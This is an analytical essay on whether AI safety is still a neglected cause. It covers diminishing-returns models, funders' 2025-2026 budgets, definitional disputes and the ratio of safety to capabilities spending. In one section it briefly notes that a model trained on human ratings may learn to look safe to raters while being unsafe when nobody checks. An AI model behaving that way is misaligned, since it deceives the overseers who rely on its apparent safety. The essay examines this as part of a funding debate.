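# Is AI safety no longer neglected? The neglectedness objection and replies

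## The argument and the theory of diminishing returns

AI safety is work meant to reduce harm from artificial intelligence systems. In a narrower sense, it is work to prevent catastrophic or existential harm from advanced AI, such as the loss of human control over systems more capable than people. Effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to find where money and careers do the most good, have long ranked this narrower kind among their top causes. They argued for it partly on the grounds that hardly anyone else funded it.

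AI companies, governments and large donors now spend much more on AI safety than they once did. According to the neglectedness objection, the next donated dollar should therefore do less good than an earlier one did, and perhaps less than it would against pandemics or malaria. In June 2024, after an effective altruism conference in London, JWS wrote in *JWS's Quick takes* that AI safety was clearly no longer "neglected" within the movement, "and possibly outside of it". Ben Millwood, another forum user, disputed that this could be clear. JWS later retracted the remark in *Reflections on EA & EAG following EAG London (2024)*, because commenters had pointed out that this was not really the relevant metric.

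### The three factors

Effective altruists compare problems by importance (or scale), tractability (or solvability) and neglectedness. The grantmaker Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, created the scheme, and the careers charity 80,000 Hours gave it a quantitative form. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* defines the factors so that they multiply to the quantity a donor cares about:

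- Importance = good done ÷ % of the problem solved
- Tractability = % of the problem solved ÷ % increase in resources
- Neglectedness = % increase in resources ÷ extra dollar

Multiplying the three factors cancels the percentages and leaves the good done per extra dollar. Neglectedness is one divided by a field's total resources, so an extra $1 million is a 1% increase for a field with $100 million and a 0.01% increase for one with $10 billion.

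Solvability, the middle term, is less intuitive. 80,000 Hours used to score it qualitatively, but later redefined it as the share of the problem that doubling resources would solve. A doubling might remove 10% to 100% of the damage where progress is easy, and perhaps 1% where it is slow.

The Oxford researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt (2016) expressed the same product using calculus. His middle term is an elasticity, which measures the proportional progress that results from a proportional increase in work. He prefers "uncrowdedness" for the last term because some people use "neglected" to mean that an area should get more resources. Much of the dispute over AI safety comes from this double meaning.

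### From the framework to the objection

Let S be spending on AI safety, and suppose that returns are logarithmic, so progress equals k·ln(S) for some constant k. Each doubling of S then adds the same amount of progress, k·ln(2). The value of the next dollar is the derivative, k/S.

If annual spending on AI safety, S, grows from $0.3 billion to $1.6 billion, the value of the next dollar falls from k/0.3 to k/1.6, which is about 19% of what it was. Doubling S used to cost another $0.3 billion a year, and now it costs another $1.6 billion and yields no more benefit than before. The spending figures are round numbers for illustration, since real totals depend heavily on what counts as safety work.

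In full, the argument runs as follows.

1. Spending on AI safety has grown several-fold. (Empirical.)
2. Returns diminish, so the next dollar buys less progress when the total is larger. (Empirical in principle, though most of the support is theoretical.)
3. The problem has not become important or tractable enough to make up for this. (Partly empirical, partly a judgement of value.)
4. So the next dollar for AI safety does less good than it used to. (Follows from 1 to 3.)
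5. Some other cause offers more good per extra dollar at present levels of spending. (Empirical, plus value judgements wherever the benefits are of different kinds.)
6. Donors should give where an extra dollar does the most good. (A moral principle, which most effective altruists on either side accept.)
7. So donors should move money from AI safety to the other cause. (Follows from 5 and 6.)

A drop in the value of a safety dollar is a reason to give elsewhere only if a particular alternative is now better, so the size of AI safety's original lead matters a great deal. In 80,000 Hours' scoring system, two points represent a factor of ten, and the organisation is reasonably confident in a ranking only when two problems differ by four points or more. Growth from $0.3 billion to $1.6 billion lowers AI safety's score by about one and a half points. An original lead of six points would still be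 comfortable, but a lead of four would shrink to two and a half, which 80,000 Hours would treat as a close call.

The result also depends on what S measures. 80,000 Hours scores annual spending, but the theory behind logarithmic returns concerns all the resources ever put into a field. If spending grows at a steady exponential rate, the two rise together and the choice makes little difference, but it matters a lot after a sudden jump. Suppose a field spent $0.3 billion a year for five years and $1.6 billion in the sixth. Its total spending has risen from $1.5 billion to $3.1 billion, so the next dollar has lost about half its value, compared with about four-fifths if S is annual spending. The total also keeps rising when annual budgets are flat, so the value of the next dollar would continue to fall.

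### Why returns might be logarithmic

In *Areas of endeavour*, Cotton-Barratt derives logarithmic returns from a model of a research field with many separate problems. In the model, the problems' difficulties are spread smoothly over several orders of magnitude, hard problems are on average no more valuable than easy ones, and no single discovery is far more valuable than the rest. If people solve the easiest problems first, each tenfold band of difficulty takes ten times as much effort to clear as the band before it. It yields about the same benefit, because it holds about as many problems. Total benefit therefore grows roughly with the logarithm of total effort.

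The result does not depend much on researchers choosing problems well. Cotton-Barratt gets roughly the same curve when they work in the best possible order, by ratio of benefit to cost. He also considers the opposite extreme, in which they know nothing and work on every problem at once. In one example, a field has 100 equally valuable problems, each 5% harder than the last, and total investment rises from 200 units to 1,000. The value of the next unit then falls to about a quarter of what it was, compared with a fifth under logarithmic returns. He warns that the logarithmic approximation can fail near the beginning or end of a field.

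*The law of logarithmic returns* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) supports its case with data on drug approvals, experience curves, quality of life and the history of research. Drug approvals are the starkest case. Scannell, writing for the OECD, reports that the number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research fell roughly a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010. It then recovered modestly, but partly because companies turned to rare diseases, where each new drug has fewer eligible patients. This is good evidence that returns can diminish severely in a technical field. It is weaker evidence that they diminish logarithmically, and weaker still about a field as young as AI safety.

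Returns may follow other curves. *Pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility*, a forum post, finds that returns are logarithmic when the cost-effectiveness of opportunities follows an inverse-square distribution, but it makes no claim about which distributions hold in practice. In the more general family, the value of the next dollar is proportional to 1/S raised to some power, and the logarithm is the case where that power is 1. The same growth in spending would leave the next dollar with 43% of its old value if the power were one half, and less than 4% if it were 2. The next dollar loses value in all of these cases, as the objection holds, but the figure of one fifth depends on returns being logarithmic.

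Some people see AI safety as one large problem, aligning advanced AI with human intentions, rather than many modest ones. Someone either solves it in time or does not. *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* considers this all-or-nothing case. Suppose the effort needed lies between a lower bound x and an upper bound y, with equal probability for each order of magnitude. If the world puts in effort E, the chance of success is ln(E/x) ÷ ln(y/x), and an extra unit of effort adds 1 ÷ (E × ln(y/x)). This gain is inversely proportional to E, as it was for Cotton-Barratt, but the reason is ignorance about the difficulty rather than the exhaustion of easy problems.

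As an invented example, suppose the required effort lies between $0.1 billion and $1,000 billion. When total effort stands at $0.3 billion, the formula gives another $1 million about a 1 in 2,800 chance of making the difference. At $1.6 billion, the chance falls to about 1 in 15,000, but that might still be an excellent use of the money if human survival is at stake. The post recommends a "moderate fatalism" about such problems, meaning that a contributor will probably not make the difference, but the small chance of doing so can justify the effort.

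### Neglected compared with what

Work on biological risk is a natural alternative for the same donors. Suppose the world spends $1 billion a year on preventing the worst biological catastrophes, and AI safety, in the narrow sense, scores ten times higher on importance and tractability combined. Under logarithmic returns, the value of the next dollar is that combined score divided by spending. This is 1/1 for biological risk and 10/S for AI safety, where S is annual AI safety spending in billions of dollars, so the two are equal when AI safety gets $10 billion a year. If AI safety gets $0.3 billion, another dollar for it would do 33 times as much good as another dollar for biological risk. At $1.6 billion, it would do about six times as much. Most of the advantage is gone at the higher level of spending, but a donor who accepts these inputs should still give to AI safety.

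The break-even point depends almost entirely on the assumed tenfold advantage. It rises to $100 billion if AI safety is 100 times better on the first two factors, and falls to $1 billion if the two problems are equal on them. AI safety spending, at $1.6 billion, has already passed the lower figure. The break-even point also moves with spending on biological risk, which will change over time.

Besides this relative test, another compares AI safety with the effort a civilisation makes when it takes a problem seriously. The usual benchmark is climate change. Governments commit very large sums to it, perhaps tens of thousands of people work on strategy and law, and many more build solar panels or batteries without thinking of the job as altruism. Researchers are even studying fallback options such as geoengineering. By that standard, a field with a budget of a billion or two is still tiny.

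Cotton-Barratt separates absolute priority, meaning how much the world should spend on a problem in total, from marginal priority, meaning how much good extra spending does now. Climate change may rank very high on the first and lower on the second, because so many others already work on it. Governments setting national budgets need the absolute notion, while an individual donor needs the marginal one. The neglectedness objection is about marginal priority, so pointing out that AI safety gets far less funding than climate change doesn't answer it. But even if the objection is right, it doesn't show that society spends enough on AI safety.

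A neglected problem gets few resources, but a problem can get plenty and still be unsolved, in the sense that the odds of success remain poor. Cancer research, for example, is well funded, and cancer is unsolved. AI safety could likewise absorb $100 billion and remain unsolved. Defenders who reply that nobody yet knows how to control very advanced AI are therefore talking about the odds of success rather than neglectedness.

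That reply has some force in the all-or-nothing model, but the correction is small. If the effort so far has not solved the problem, we can rule out the easiest possibilities, which raises the chance that the next dollar succeeds. With the invented numbers above, the value of a dollar then falls to 24% of its earlier level instead of 19%.

### Replies to the objection

The most direct reply is that importance has risen along with spending. To offset growth in spending from $0.3 billion to $1.6 billion, importance and tractability together must have grown a little more than fivefold. For someone who put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 2% a decade ago and puts it at 11% today, the rise in importance alone is enough. But probabilities can't exceed 100%, so for someone who already put the chance at 50%, importance can at most double this way. The reply therefore works better for recent converts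 than for early advocates, who would need to argue that the work has become more tractable, for instance because researchers can now experiment on capable systems instead of reasoning about hypothetical ones.

Another reply appeals to increasing returns. People starting a new field have to train the first researchers, set up the first institutions and work out which questions make sense, so early spending may achieve less than later spending. In an extreme case, such as a vaccine programme for a new pandemic, going from $1 million to $2 million achieves almost nothing because neither sum could get doses to billions of people, while going from $100 billion to $200 billion might achieve a lot. If AI safety still had increasing returns, growth would have made the next dollar more valuable. 80,000 Hours thinks increasing returns might occur at very small scales within a problem area, though it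 is unsure even of that, and considers them more likely within single organisations. The reply was probably stronger when only a handful of people worked on AI safety. Now that spending exceeds $1 billion a year, it applies better to particular new projects than to the field as a whole.

Expected future spending complicates both sides' arguments. In the all-or-nothing model, E is everything the rest of the world will spend before the deadline, not just this year's budget. Suppose donors in 2015 expected the world to spend $20 billion on safety before the most dangerous systems arrived, and suppose they expect the same today. Annual budgets have then grown as forecast, and in that model only unforeseen growth reduces the value of a dollar. This weakens the objection, but it also means that early advocates who pointed to the tiny budgets of the time overstated how neglected the problem was.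 80,000 Hours advises people to consider where resources are heading, but has no general method for accounting for future effort.

80,000 Hours regards neglectedness as a good sign only when other people ignore a problem for bad reasons, such as placing little value on what is at stake. Someone who cares about an outcome X times more than the average person should expect working on it to have roughly X times the impact, judged by their own values. Many donors to AI safety think society undervalues future generations. If companies have raised safety spending mainly to protect their products, society still undervalues those generations, and work that benefits only future people may be almost as short of money as before.

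### Neglectedness as a shortcut

Critics of the framework go further and question whether anyone should consult neglectedness. Donors want to know how much good an extra dollar does. If they can estimate all three factors, they already have that number. If they can estimate it directly, they don't need to know how much others spend or assume that returns diminish. In global health, for example, a donor can compare the cost of adding a year of healthy life through bed nets with the cost of doing so through a rich country's hospitals. Low spending in poor countries helps explain why the two costs differ, but a donor who has both figures can compare them without that explanation.

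80,000 Hours agrees that direct comparison is sensible where the data exist. It reserves the three factors for political advocacy, original research and fields with no well-studied interventions, which cover most AI safety work. People may also have firmer intuitions about how bad a catastrophe would be, or how much twice as many researchers would achieve, than about the effect of $1,000. These are fair reasons to use the framework for a first look, but poor reasons to rely on it alone when deciding where millions of dollars go. That limit applies to objectors as much as to the people they criticise.

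A neglectedness score also depends on how the problem is defined. Poverty receives plenty of funding, but helping one poor person who gets no aid could be counted as a separate problem, with a budget of zero and an infinite neglectedness score, even though helping that person does no more good than helping a neighbour. 80,000 Hours warns that narrow problems tend to look better than broad ones, and insists that importance and neglectedness refer to the same problem. A calculation breaks this rule if it pairs the stakes of human extinction with spending on every kind of AI harm, including biased hiring software, which makes AI safety look more crowded than it is. Pairing the stakes of all AI harm with the budgets of a few specialist charities makes it look more neglected than it is.

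Even an accurate score for a problem can mislead funders about which projects to support within it. *There can be highly neglected solutions to less-neglected problems* argues that people should look for neglected solutions as well as neglected problems, but concedes that solutions are harder to list because nobody has thought of some of them yet. *Understanding and evaluating EA's cause prioritisation*, a doctoral thesis chapter, says effective altruists usually rank problems first and then look for good interventions within the best ones. It quotes an account of the framework which concedes that outstanding opportunities may lie in low-ranked causes. A crowded field can contain an underfunded project, so growth in total safety spending does not determine the value of any particular grant.

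Multiplying average importance by average tractability can mislead when the two are correlated. *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* illustrates this with a box that holds one of two puzzles, chosen by a coin toss. One pays $1,000 and is practically impossible, and the other pays $1 and is trivially easy. The average prize is about $500 and the average chance of success is about a half, which suggests that an attempt is worth $250. The true expected value is under $1, because the large prize comes only with the practically impossible puzzle. AI safety may have a similar structure. If catastrophe is likely mainly in the worlds where alignment is very hard, then safety work achieves least in the worlds where it matters most, and multiplying the averages overstates the value of a donation at any level of spending.

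## How much is spent, and what counts as safety work

Spending on AI safety in the narrow sense was about $9 million in 2017. The philosopher Toby Ord estimated in *The Precipice* that it was $10 million to $50 million in 2020. Forum estimates for 2022 ranged from $200 million to $300 million, but the three main safety funds gave only about $80 million in total in 2023. The FTX Future Fund explains part of the gap, since it gave roughly $32 million to AI safety in 2022 before FTX went bankrupt. The rest is probably due to differences in what the figures count as safety spending.

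### Philanthropic money

Coefficient Giving is by far the largest funder. It committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). These figures cover technical safety research, security, and "fieldbuilding", which means training people and setting up organisations. They exclude its biosecurity grants, which had passed $150 million for 2026 by September. In August 2026 alone, Coefficient committed slightly more to AI safety than in all of 2025.

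Multi-year commitments can be much larger than annual spending. Coefficient's grantmakers recently recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical safety lab, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. These commitments total about $138 million but give the two organisations only about $58 million a year to spend.

Even the figures for Coefficient's 2025 spending differ. Its public database shows $324 million from its main AI fund, and its own total is $351 million. A third figure, $409 million, comes from the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (1 November 2026), which also covers the other main funders and is published by Manifund, an online platform for funding charitable projects. The bulletin adds $85 million from a second Coefficient fund, for opportunities in global catastrophic risk, to the $324 million.

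| Funder | 2025 ($ million) | Expected 2026 ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
| Astralis Foundation | not given | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 40 |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 |
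| Four smaller funders | 7 | 33 |
| Sum | 566 | 1,852 |

The 2026 total is more than three times the 2025 total, but much of it consists of targets and guesses. Longview's $200 million comes from a recruitment page that it has since taken down. Macroscopic's $100 million is the most it plans to give across all its focus areas, some of them unrelated to AI. Astralis had raised a little over $60 million of its $100 million target by August.

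The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, is the hardest to assess. In June 2026 it said it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience". The $250 million figure is Manifund's own extrapolation. By 1 November the foundation had not published a list of those grants. Its programme covers biological and cyber defence, the safety of AI models, and AI's effects on young people, so nobody outside can tell how much of the money is for safety in the narrow sense.

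If the OpenAI Foundation gives nothing that counts as safety work, Longview and Macroscopic only repeat their 2025 totals, and Astralis stops at $60 million, the sum for 2026 would fall by $500 million to about $1.35 billion, still more than twice the 2025 figure. But the growth depends on Coefficient, which accounts for over half of the expected total.

Some money also appears in the table twice. Coefficient gave $25.6 million over three years to BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that now makes small grants of its own, and the Tactical Opportunities Fund makes some of its grants through Manifund. Manifund thinks this overlap doesn't change the overall picture. The funders most likely to be passing on money from others in the table are Lightcone Commons, the Tactical Opportunities Fund, BlueDot, Manifund and the Transformative AI Fund. Removing all five would cut the 2026 sum by only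 about $108 million, or 6%.

The bulletin also estimates how many people at each funder work on AI safety. The total is about 140 full-time staff, including 75 at Coefficient. These staff give money away, and the number of people doing the research is larger and harder to establish.

### Governments and companies

The UK government's AI Security Institute tests leading AI models before release and researches ways to make them safer. It has a budget of £66 million (about $88 million) a year and more than 100 technical staff. It also has priority access to public computing facilities worth over £1.5 billion, but other researchers use them too, so their full value should not be counted as safety spending.

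In October 2026 the government announced another £120 million for the institute (Hürriyet Daily News, *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*). This was part of a package of about £600 million ($800 million), aimed mainly at health and security threats from AI. The largest share goes to biosecurity, including £100 million for a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats and £65 million for countermeasures against pathogens (Reuters, *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding*, 2026). Whether a pathogen laboratory counts as AI safety depends on the definition. Coefficient would presumably classify a similar grant as biosecurity.

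The institute also runs the Alignment Project, a fund of over £27 million that supports about 60 research projects. Its backers include government bodies in Britain, Canada and Australia; the companies OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services; and philanthropic funders such as Schmidt Sciences. Separate totals for government, company and charitable spending could each include the same £27 million.

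In the United States, the research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation run AI Forge, a programme for university research on understanding and controlling AI systems. It works with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that evaluates AI models, and offers one-year awards of about $1.5 million.

Spending inside AI companies is the largest uncertainty in any total. One way to estimate it is to multiply the number of safety staff by the cost per person. In 2023, plausible team sizes were 5 to 20 people at DeepMind, the same at OpenAI, 10 to 40 at Anthropic and 5 to 15 at the smaller company Conjecture. Allowing $300,000 to $600,000 a person for salary and overheads gives about $32 million a year for the four, with a range of $19 million to $54 million. This estimate was probably too low even for 2023, because the overhead figures came from the accounts of nonprofits,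 which use much less computing power than a company like OpenAI. It is also a poor guide to spending in 2026, when the companies are far larger.

Counting people also requires deciding who does safety work. Someone who trains a model to refuse requests for weapons advice may be on a product team, and a safety researcher may spend half the week on reliability problems that annoy customers.

Gifts from companies are easier to see. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* describes a fund of over $10 million that leading AI developers and philanthropists set up in late 2023. More recent gifts are larger but often come in kind. In October 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia pledged computing power "valued at $250 million" over five years to UK research on the safety and security of AI agents. OpenAI and Anthropic offered the UK biosecurity initiative up to £200 million in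 credits for using their models. A credit costs the company less than its list price if the computing capacity would otherwise be idle, and it is worth less than cash to a recipient who would rather hire someone.

### Yearly and cumulative totals

Much larger figures than these circulate, often because they cover many years. *Announcing Trace* introduced a Manifund database that held $2.8 billion of AI safety funding when it opened in August 2026, with grants going back to 2003. By November the total had risen to $3.5 billion, because of newly added records as well as new grants. The database includes rough estimates for funders that publish nothing. For the Tactical Opportunities Fund, it itemises only 9% of the money. AI software assigns most of the grants' cause labels, and Manifund warns that these labels may be wrong.

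Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a critic of what she calls the "AI doom" movement, has also mapped its funding. Her count in Fortune (2025) was more than $1 billion from a handful of donors, including the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, whose money supports Coefficient, and Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, cited her work as evidence that public distrust of AI is manufactured. By October 2026 her total had reached about $2.9 billion. It adds together past grants, transfers between organisations and projected giving, so it measures how much money the network has attracted or may attract and can't be compared with an annual budget.

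Cumulative totals suit the theory behind logarithmic returns, but for that purpose they should exclude projections and count each dollar once, when someone spends it on the work itself.

### Which harms count

Research on keeping control of highly capable AI is widely accepted as safety work. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, treat philanthropy against extreme risks as a separate sector. People disagree about whether to count work on robustness (whether systems work in unfamiliar conditions), bias, computer security and the protection of children. All of this is AI safety in the broad sense, but its relevance to catastrophe varies widely. Stronger security may stop a hostile government from stealing a dangerous model, while fairer hiring software helps job applicants a lot but does almost nothing to prevent human extinction.

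When the stakes are extinction, a matching count would include all spending that lowers that risk, whatever its label, but budgets do not always list such spending separately. The AI Security Institute, for example, funds research on alignment and loss of control from the same budget as its work on cyberattacks and AI's influence on people's opinions.

Some critics reject the narrow category. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) want policy to focus more on holding people accountable for AI systems and less on artificial general intelligence and the far future, though they say they also take long-term risks seriously. A donor who shares their priorities could accept every figure in the table of funders and still think accountability work is neglected, because these funders give mostly for other purposes.

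What is counted as safety work can affect the spending total more than several years of growth. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* counted about $12 million of Coefficient's grants for technical alignment and oversight in 2024. Coefficient's own figure for that year, which also covers security, fieldbuilding and other technical work, is 14 times as large. Defenders of AI safety could fairly have said at the time that the core problem was getting very little money, even if the total was large. That reply is now much weaker, because in 2026 Coefficient gave $160 million to Resolution, a new organisation for alignment research. That grant is 13 times Transformer's count for 2024.

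### Training that makes products usable

AI companies train chatbots on human ratings. People compare several answers to the same question, and the company adjusts the model to give more answers like the ones they prefer. Researchers interested in safety helped develop the method. It makes models less abusive and more likely to follow instructions, and it also turned language models into products people would pay for.

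The case for counting this as safety work is that a system that ignores its users' intentions is dangerous, and companies have now spent heavily on correcting that. Their commercial motive doesn't matter, because neglectedness depends on how much useful effort a problem gets, not on the reasons for that effort. Objectors can add that the incentive to do this work grows as AI takes on more important jobs, since a business won't let an agent it can't trust manage its accounts.

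One argument against counting this work is that a model trained to please raters may learn to look safe to them without being safe when nobody can check its output. Companies also have less reason to fix faults that customers never notice. If the most dangerous failures are ones that raters and customers miss, billions spent on making chatbots polite and obedient might reduce catastrophic risk only slightly. The arguments for and against counting it each seem right about part of the work, which suggests counting only a small fraction of the spending. Nobody knows what fraction, and company budgets are so large that the total depends heavily on the answer.

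### Academic work in neighbouring fields

The same difficulty applies to university research, because many academics work on making AI systems more robust, transparent or predictable without mentioning existential risk. If even a little of that research helps make advanced AI safer, it could contribute as much as the work of people who deliberately try to reduce existential risk.

Around 2020, perhaps 84,000 to 103,000 academic computer scientists worked on AI. If 90,000 did, and they spent 2% of their effort on the safety of existing systems and another 2% on capabilities research with a safety benefit, that work was equivalent to 3,600 researchers. If a fifth of it carries over to advanced AI, the equivalent falls to 720. If undirected work is also 80% less effective than work aimed at the problem, those 720 are worth about 144 specialists. For comparison, an annual review of the specialist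 field in 2019 covered roughly 110 researchers.

Apart from the headcount and the 80% discount, these inputs are invented, and small changes to them greatly affect the result. Raising the discount from 80% to 98% reduces the 144 specialists to 14. Sceptics defend a discount that large by arguing that the hardest alignment problems need sustained attention, and that people working on something else will rarely solve them by accident. For instance, much research on explaining AI decisions aims to increase users' trust and may reveal little about how a model works inside. But universities also have many more senior researchers who can train newcomers, which a headcount doesn't capture.

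Another reply is that every cause has such spillovers. Zoologists learn things that help farm animals, and biomedical research contributes to the study of ageing, yet few people would conclude that animal welfare is well funded because zoology is. If every cause received indirect help in the same proportion, counting it would not change their ranking. That is a good answer to anyone who counts spillovers only for AI safety, but the proportions surely differ, and counting spillovers matters most for causes with tiny direct budgets, as AI safety had. 80,000 Hours usually scores only direct effort and tries to account for indirect effort under solvability, because doubling the direct effort solves less of the problem when most progress comes from outside.

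Counting academic work makes AI safety look less neglected at any given time, but it also makes the recent growth look proportionally smaller, which objectors may not welcome. The philanthropic sums above rose from $566 million to $1,852 million. Under logarithmic returns, that would leave the next dollar worth 31% as much as before. If academic work were worth a steady $500 million a year, total effort would have risen from $1,066 million to $2,352 million, and the next dollar would be worth 45% as much as before.

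### Safety research that tracks capability

*Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) tested whether progress on safety benchmarks is really progress in general capability. The paper collected dozens of models' scores on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, and combined them into a single capability score, using the weights that best accounted for the differences between models. It then calculated how closely each safety benchmark's ranking of the models matched their ranking by capability.

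Many of the safety scores correlated closely with general capability. More capable models did better on tests of whether they repeat popular misconceptions, on tests of moral knowledge, and in human ratings of helpfulness. The correlation was much weaker for several measures of bias and of resistance to "jailbreaks", which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. It was negative for tests of knowledge useful for making weapons, where more capable models were more hazardous.

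The study gives a reason to exclude some work from the total. If scores on a benchmark rise whenever companies build a bigger model, a grant to raise them adds little. The study gives equally good reason to include work on bias and jailbreaks, which a strict focus on existential risk might leave out. But a correlation across existing models doesn't prove that a research topic is useless; truthfulness, for example, might matter enormously for safety even if it usually improves with capability. The study also examined benchmarks, not budgets, so we can't use it to calculate what share of safety spending to exclude.

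### One year counted two ways

The narrow count below includes the funders in Manifund's bulletin, except the OpenAI Foundation, plus the AI Security Institute's regular budget. The broad count adds the OpenAI Foundation's programme, Coefficient's biosecurity grants up to September, and a fifth of Nvidia's five-year pledge. Figures are for 2026, in millions of dollars, and rounded.

| | Narrow | Broad |
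|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, AI safety | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Other philanthropic funders | 600 | 600 |
| UK AI Security Institute | 90 | 90 |
| OpenAI Foundation, AI resilience | – | 250 |
| Coefficient Giving, biosecurity | – | 150 |
| Nvidia, computing power | – | 50 |
| Total | 1,690 | 2,140 |

Neither total includes companies' internal work, academic research in neighbouring fields, the US and EU government bodies, or the UK package of October 2026, which would add up to $800 million if it were all counted in one year. The same narrow count for 2025 comes to about $650 million, so spending grew about 2.6-fold in one year. If returns to annual spending are logarithmic, the next dollar would do about 39% as much good as it would have done a year earlier.

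## Comparing safety spending with capabilities spending

Defenders of AI safety usually answer the objection by pointing out that companies spend far more on capabilities than on safety. Capabilities spending covers the research, computing power and engineering that make AI systems more able. Safety budgets have grown, but capabilities spending is growing too.

### How large the gap is

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent over $210 billion on data centres, chips and other capital goods in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, according to Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026). They expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion over the whole year, which is nearly three times the level of two years ago, as Chang notes in *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny* (2026). Not all of this money goes on capabilities, since Amazon also builds warehouses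 and much of the computing power runs existing products for customers.

The accounts of leading AI developers give a closer measure. OpenAI had revenue of $10 billion in the third quarter and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, as Dina reports in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). Its adjusted costs were therefore $20.9 billion, or about $227 million a day. The main AI safety funders expect to give about $1.85 billion in all of 2026, which OpenAI would spend in roughly eight days at that rate.

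The adjusted loss leaves out $2.6 billion of pay in company shares, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), a Chinese financial news report. Including it brings OpenAI's costs to about $23.5 billion. Anthropic had revenue of $16.96 billion and an operating loss of $567 million, so it spent about $17.5 billion. Together the two companies were spending at a rate of about $160 billion a year, roughly 95 times the narrow count of safety spending for 2026, $1.69 billion. Adding the cloud companies' capital spending would be wrong, because OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their computing power from those companies.

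These costs include serving customers, selling subscriptions and paying the companies' own safety teams. Even on the cautious assumption that only half the money goes toward making models more capable, the ratio of capabilities spending to safety spending is about 47 to 1.

It is less clear that the gap is widening in relative terms. The narrow count of safety spending grew about 2.6-fold in a year, while the four large companies' capital spending grew 1.8-fold, judging by the third quarter. If that rate held for the full year, capital spending fell from about 610 times safety spending in 2025 to about 430 times in 2026. OpenAI's costs have grown faster than the four companies' capital spending. The Decoder's *OpenAI burned through $1.22 per dollar earned* gives first-quarter figures that imply adjusted costs of about $12.7 billion, up around 65% in two quarters. At that pace they would grow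 2.7-fold in a year, about as fast as safety spending. In absolute terms, the gap has grown enormously on any of these measures.

Counts of research papers also show a large gap. The Emerging Technology Observatory, a project at Georgetown University, used software to sort AI papers by topic and reported in 2024 that about 30,000 papers from 2017 to 2022 concerned safety. That was roughly 2% of all AI research, although the number of safety papers per year about quadrupled over the period. The count defines safety broadly and leaves out unpublished company research. The share in the narrow sense was probably much smaller, since the 110 or so specialists in 2019 equalled only about 0.1% of the number of academics working on AI.

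### Whether the ratio answers the objection

Suppose that safety depends only on the ratio of safety spending, S, to capabilities spending, C, and that returns are logarithmic. Progress is then k·ln(S/C), which equals k·ln(S) − k·ln(C). More capabilities spending makes the world less safe in this model, but the next safety dollar adds k/S regardless of C. When S grows from $0.3 billion to $1.6 billion, the amount the next dollar adds falls to 19% of its earlier value, whether C is $16 billion or $1.6 trillion.

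A different formula treats spending as a raffle in which each dollar buys a ticket. If S is safety spending and C is capabilities spending, the chance of a good outcome is S/(S+C), and the next safety dollar adds C/(S+C)². With C at $160 billion, raising S from $0.3 billion to $1.6 billion lowers the value of the next safety dollar by less than 2%. The drop is small because safety still holds under 1% of the tickets, so a new safety ticket takes very little of its chance of winning from existing safety tickets.

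Doubling C in the same formula, however, roughly halves the value of the next dollar, and growth in C lowers that value whenever C is larger than S. A defender who relies on the raffle can say that growth in safety budgets has barely weakened the case for giving, but must then accept that growth in capabilities budgets has weakened it a lot.

The raffle's result also depends on how tickets are allotted. If each side's tickets are proportional to the square root of its spending, safety spending again has diminishing returns. The table gives the value of the next safety dollar as a percentage of its value when S is $0.3 billion and C is $160 billion.

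| Formula | S rises to $1.6 billion | C then doubles to $320 billion |
|---|---|---|
| k·ln(S/C) | 19% | 19% |
| √S/(√S+√C) | 39% | 29% |
| S/(S+C) | 98% | 50% |

These formulas are only illustrations, and nobody has measured which is closest to the truth. Different kinds of safety work probably follow different ones. Once someone has found a method for detecting deception in language models, it works just as well if other people buy more chips, which favours the logarithm. Competition for lawmakers' attention or for a limited supply of talented researchers is more like a raffle.

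The comparison with capabilities spending helps defenders most where safety work, such as testing and monitoring, has to keep up with the number and power of new systems. Suppose that adequate testing and monitoring cost 5% of capabilities spending, or $8 billion a year, and that every dollar up to that level is equally useful. With $1.6 billion, the field could do only a fifth of the work, and the next dollar would be as useful as the first. Further growth in capabilities spending would enlarge the backlog. But this argument depends on roughly constant returns to the work, which a defender would need to show separately.

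Capabilities spending can also raise the value of a safety dollar by making dangerous systems arrive sooner. If the world spends $2 billion a year on safety and the deadline in the all-or-nothing model moves from ten years away to five, the world will spend $10 billion before the deadline instead of $20 billion, and the next dollar is worth twice as much. This is probably the best version of the defenders' reply. It applies only to projects that can produce results in the time left, so it supports grants to experienced teams more than, say, scholarships for undergraduates.

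### Whether safety needs comparable sums

Even a ratio of 95 to 1 doesn't show that safety is underfunded, because safety research may need much less money than training does. Training a leading model is expensive because it takes so much computing power, but a researcher can study the finished model for a tiny fraction of that cost. The AI Security Institute spends less in a year of testing leading models than OpenAI spends in ten hours.

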